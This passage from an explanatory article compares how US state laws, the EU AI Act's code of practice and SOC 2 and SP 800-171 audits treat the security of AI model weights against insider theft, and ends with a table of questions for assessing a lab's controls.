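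The law's requirement to report theft is much weaker. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. So a lab might not have to report that an engineer sold its best model to a competitor.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. These audits could become the first regular outside check on labs' safety frameworks in the United States. As with a SOC 2 examination, how much they help secure model weights will depend on whether auditors test the controls on research clusters or mainly read the documents.

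The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its security chapter state which attackers they intend to withstand, which must include insiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights include encryption, a register of everywhere the weights are stored, and background checks on people who could reach them. Signatories also report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, to the EU within five days, even if no one is hurt.

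Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so its duties in Europe concerning insiders are more specific than anything its complaint describes. Those European commitments may be a better guide to its security than the three items on its list.

None of these four instruments requires a lab to obtain a SOC 2 report or adopt SP 800-171. A lab can use either as supporting evidence, but it still has to explain how it protects the weights.

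### Questions to put to a lab

How much someone can find out about a lab's security depends on their relationship to the lab. A customer can usually see the SOC 2 report. An investor, insurer or board member may be able to insist on seeing internal records, and a court can order a company to produce them. A member of the public will seldom learn much by asking.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
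|---|---|
| Which attackers, and which insiders, does the lab not claim to withstand? | The current safety framework and latest risk report, with a list of redactions |
| Did the SOC 2 examination cover the research clusters and the checkpoint store, and for which months? | The system description and the auditor's opinion in the Type II report |
| Which tests of access removal, data movement and monitoring failed? | The tests and results in the same report |
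| Which secrets did the lab treat as CUI, and what values did it choose for SP 800-171's blanks? | The system security plan and the plan of action for unfinished items |
| Which of the SP 800-171 findings rest on a test and not only on an interview or a policy? | The assessment report |
| Did every laptop that opened the code repository last month have working disk encryption? | The device management report, matched against the repository's own log |
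| How many people can copy weights, and can any of them do it alone? | The access list for weight storage and a month of approval records |
| Which routes out of the cluster are exempt from the egress limit? | The network rules and the register of exceptions |
| What did the lab check when its last ten engineers left, and on what date? | The completed departure checklists and the log reviews attached to them |
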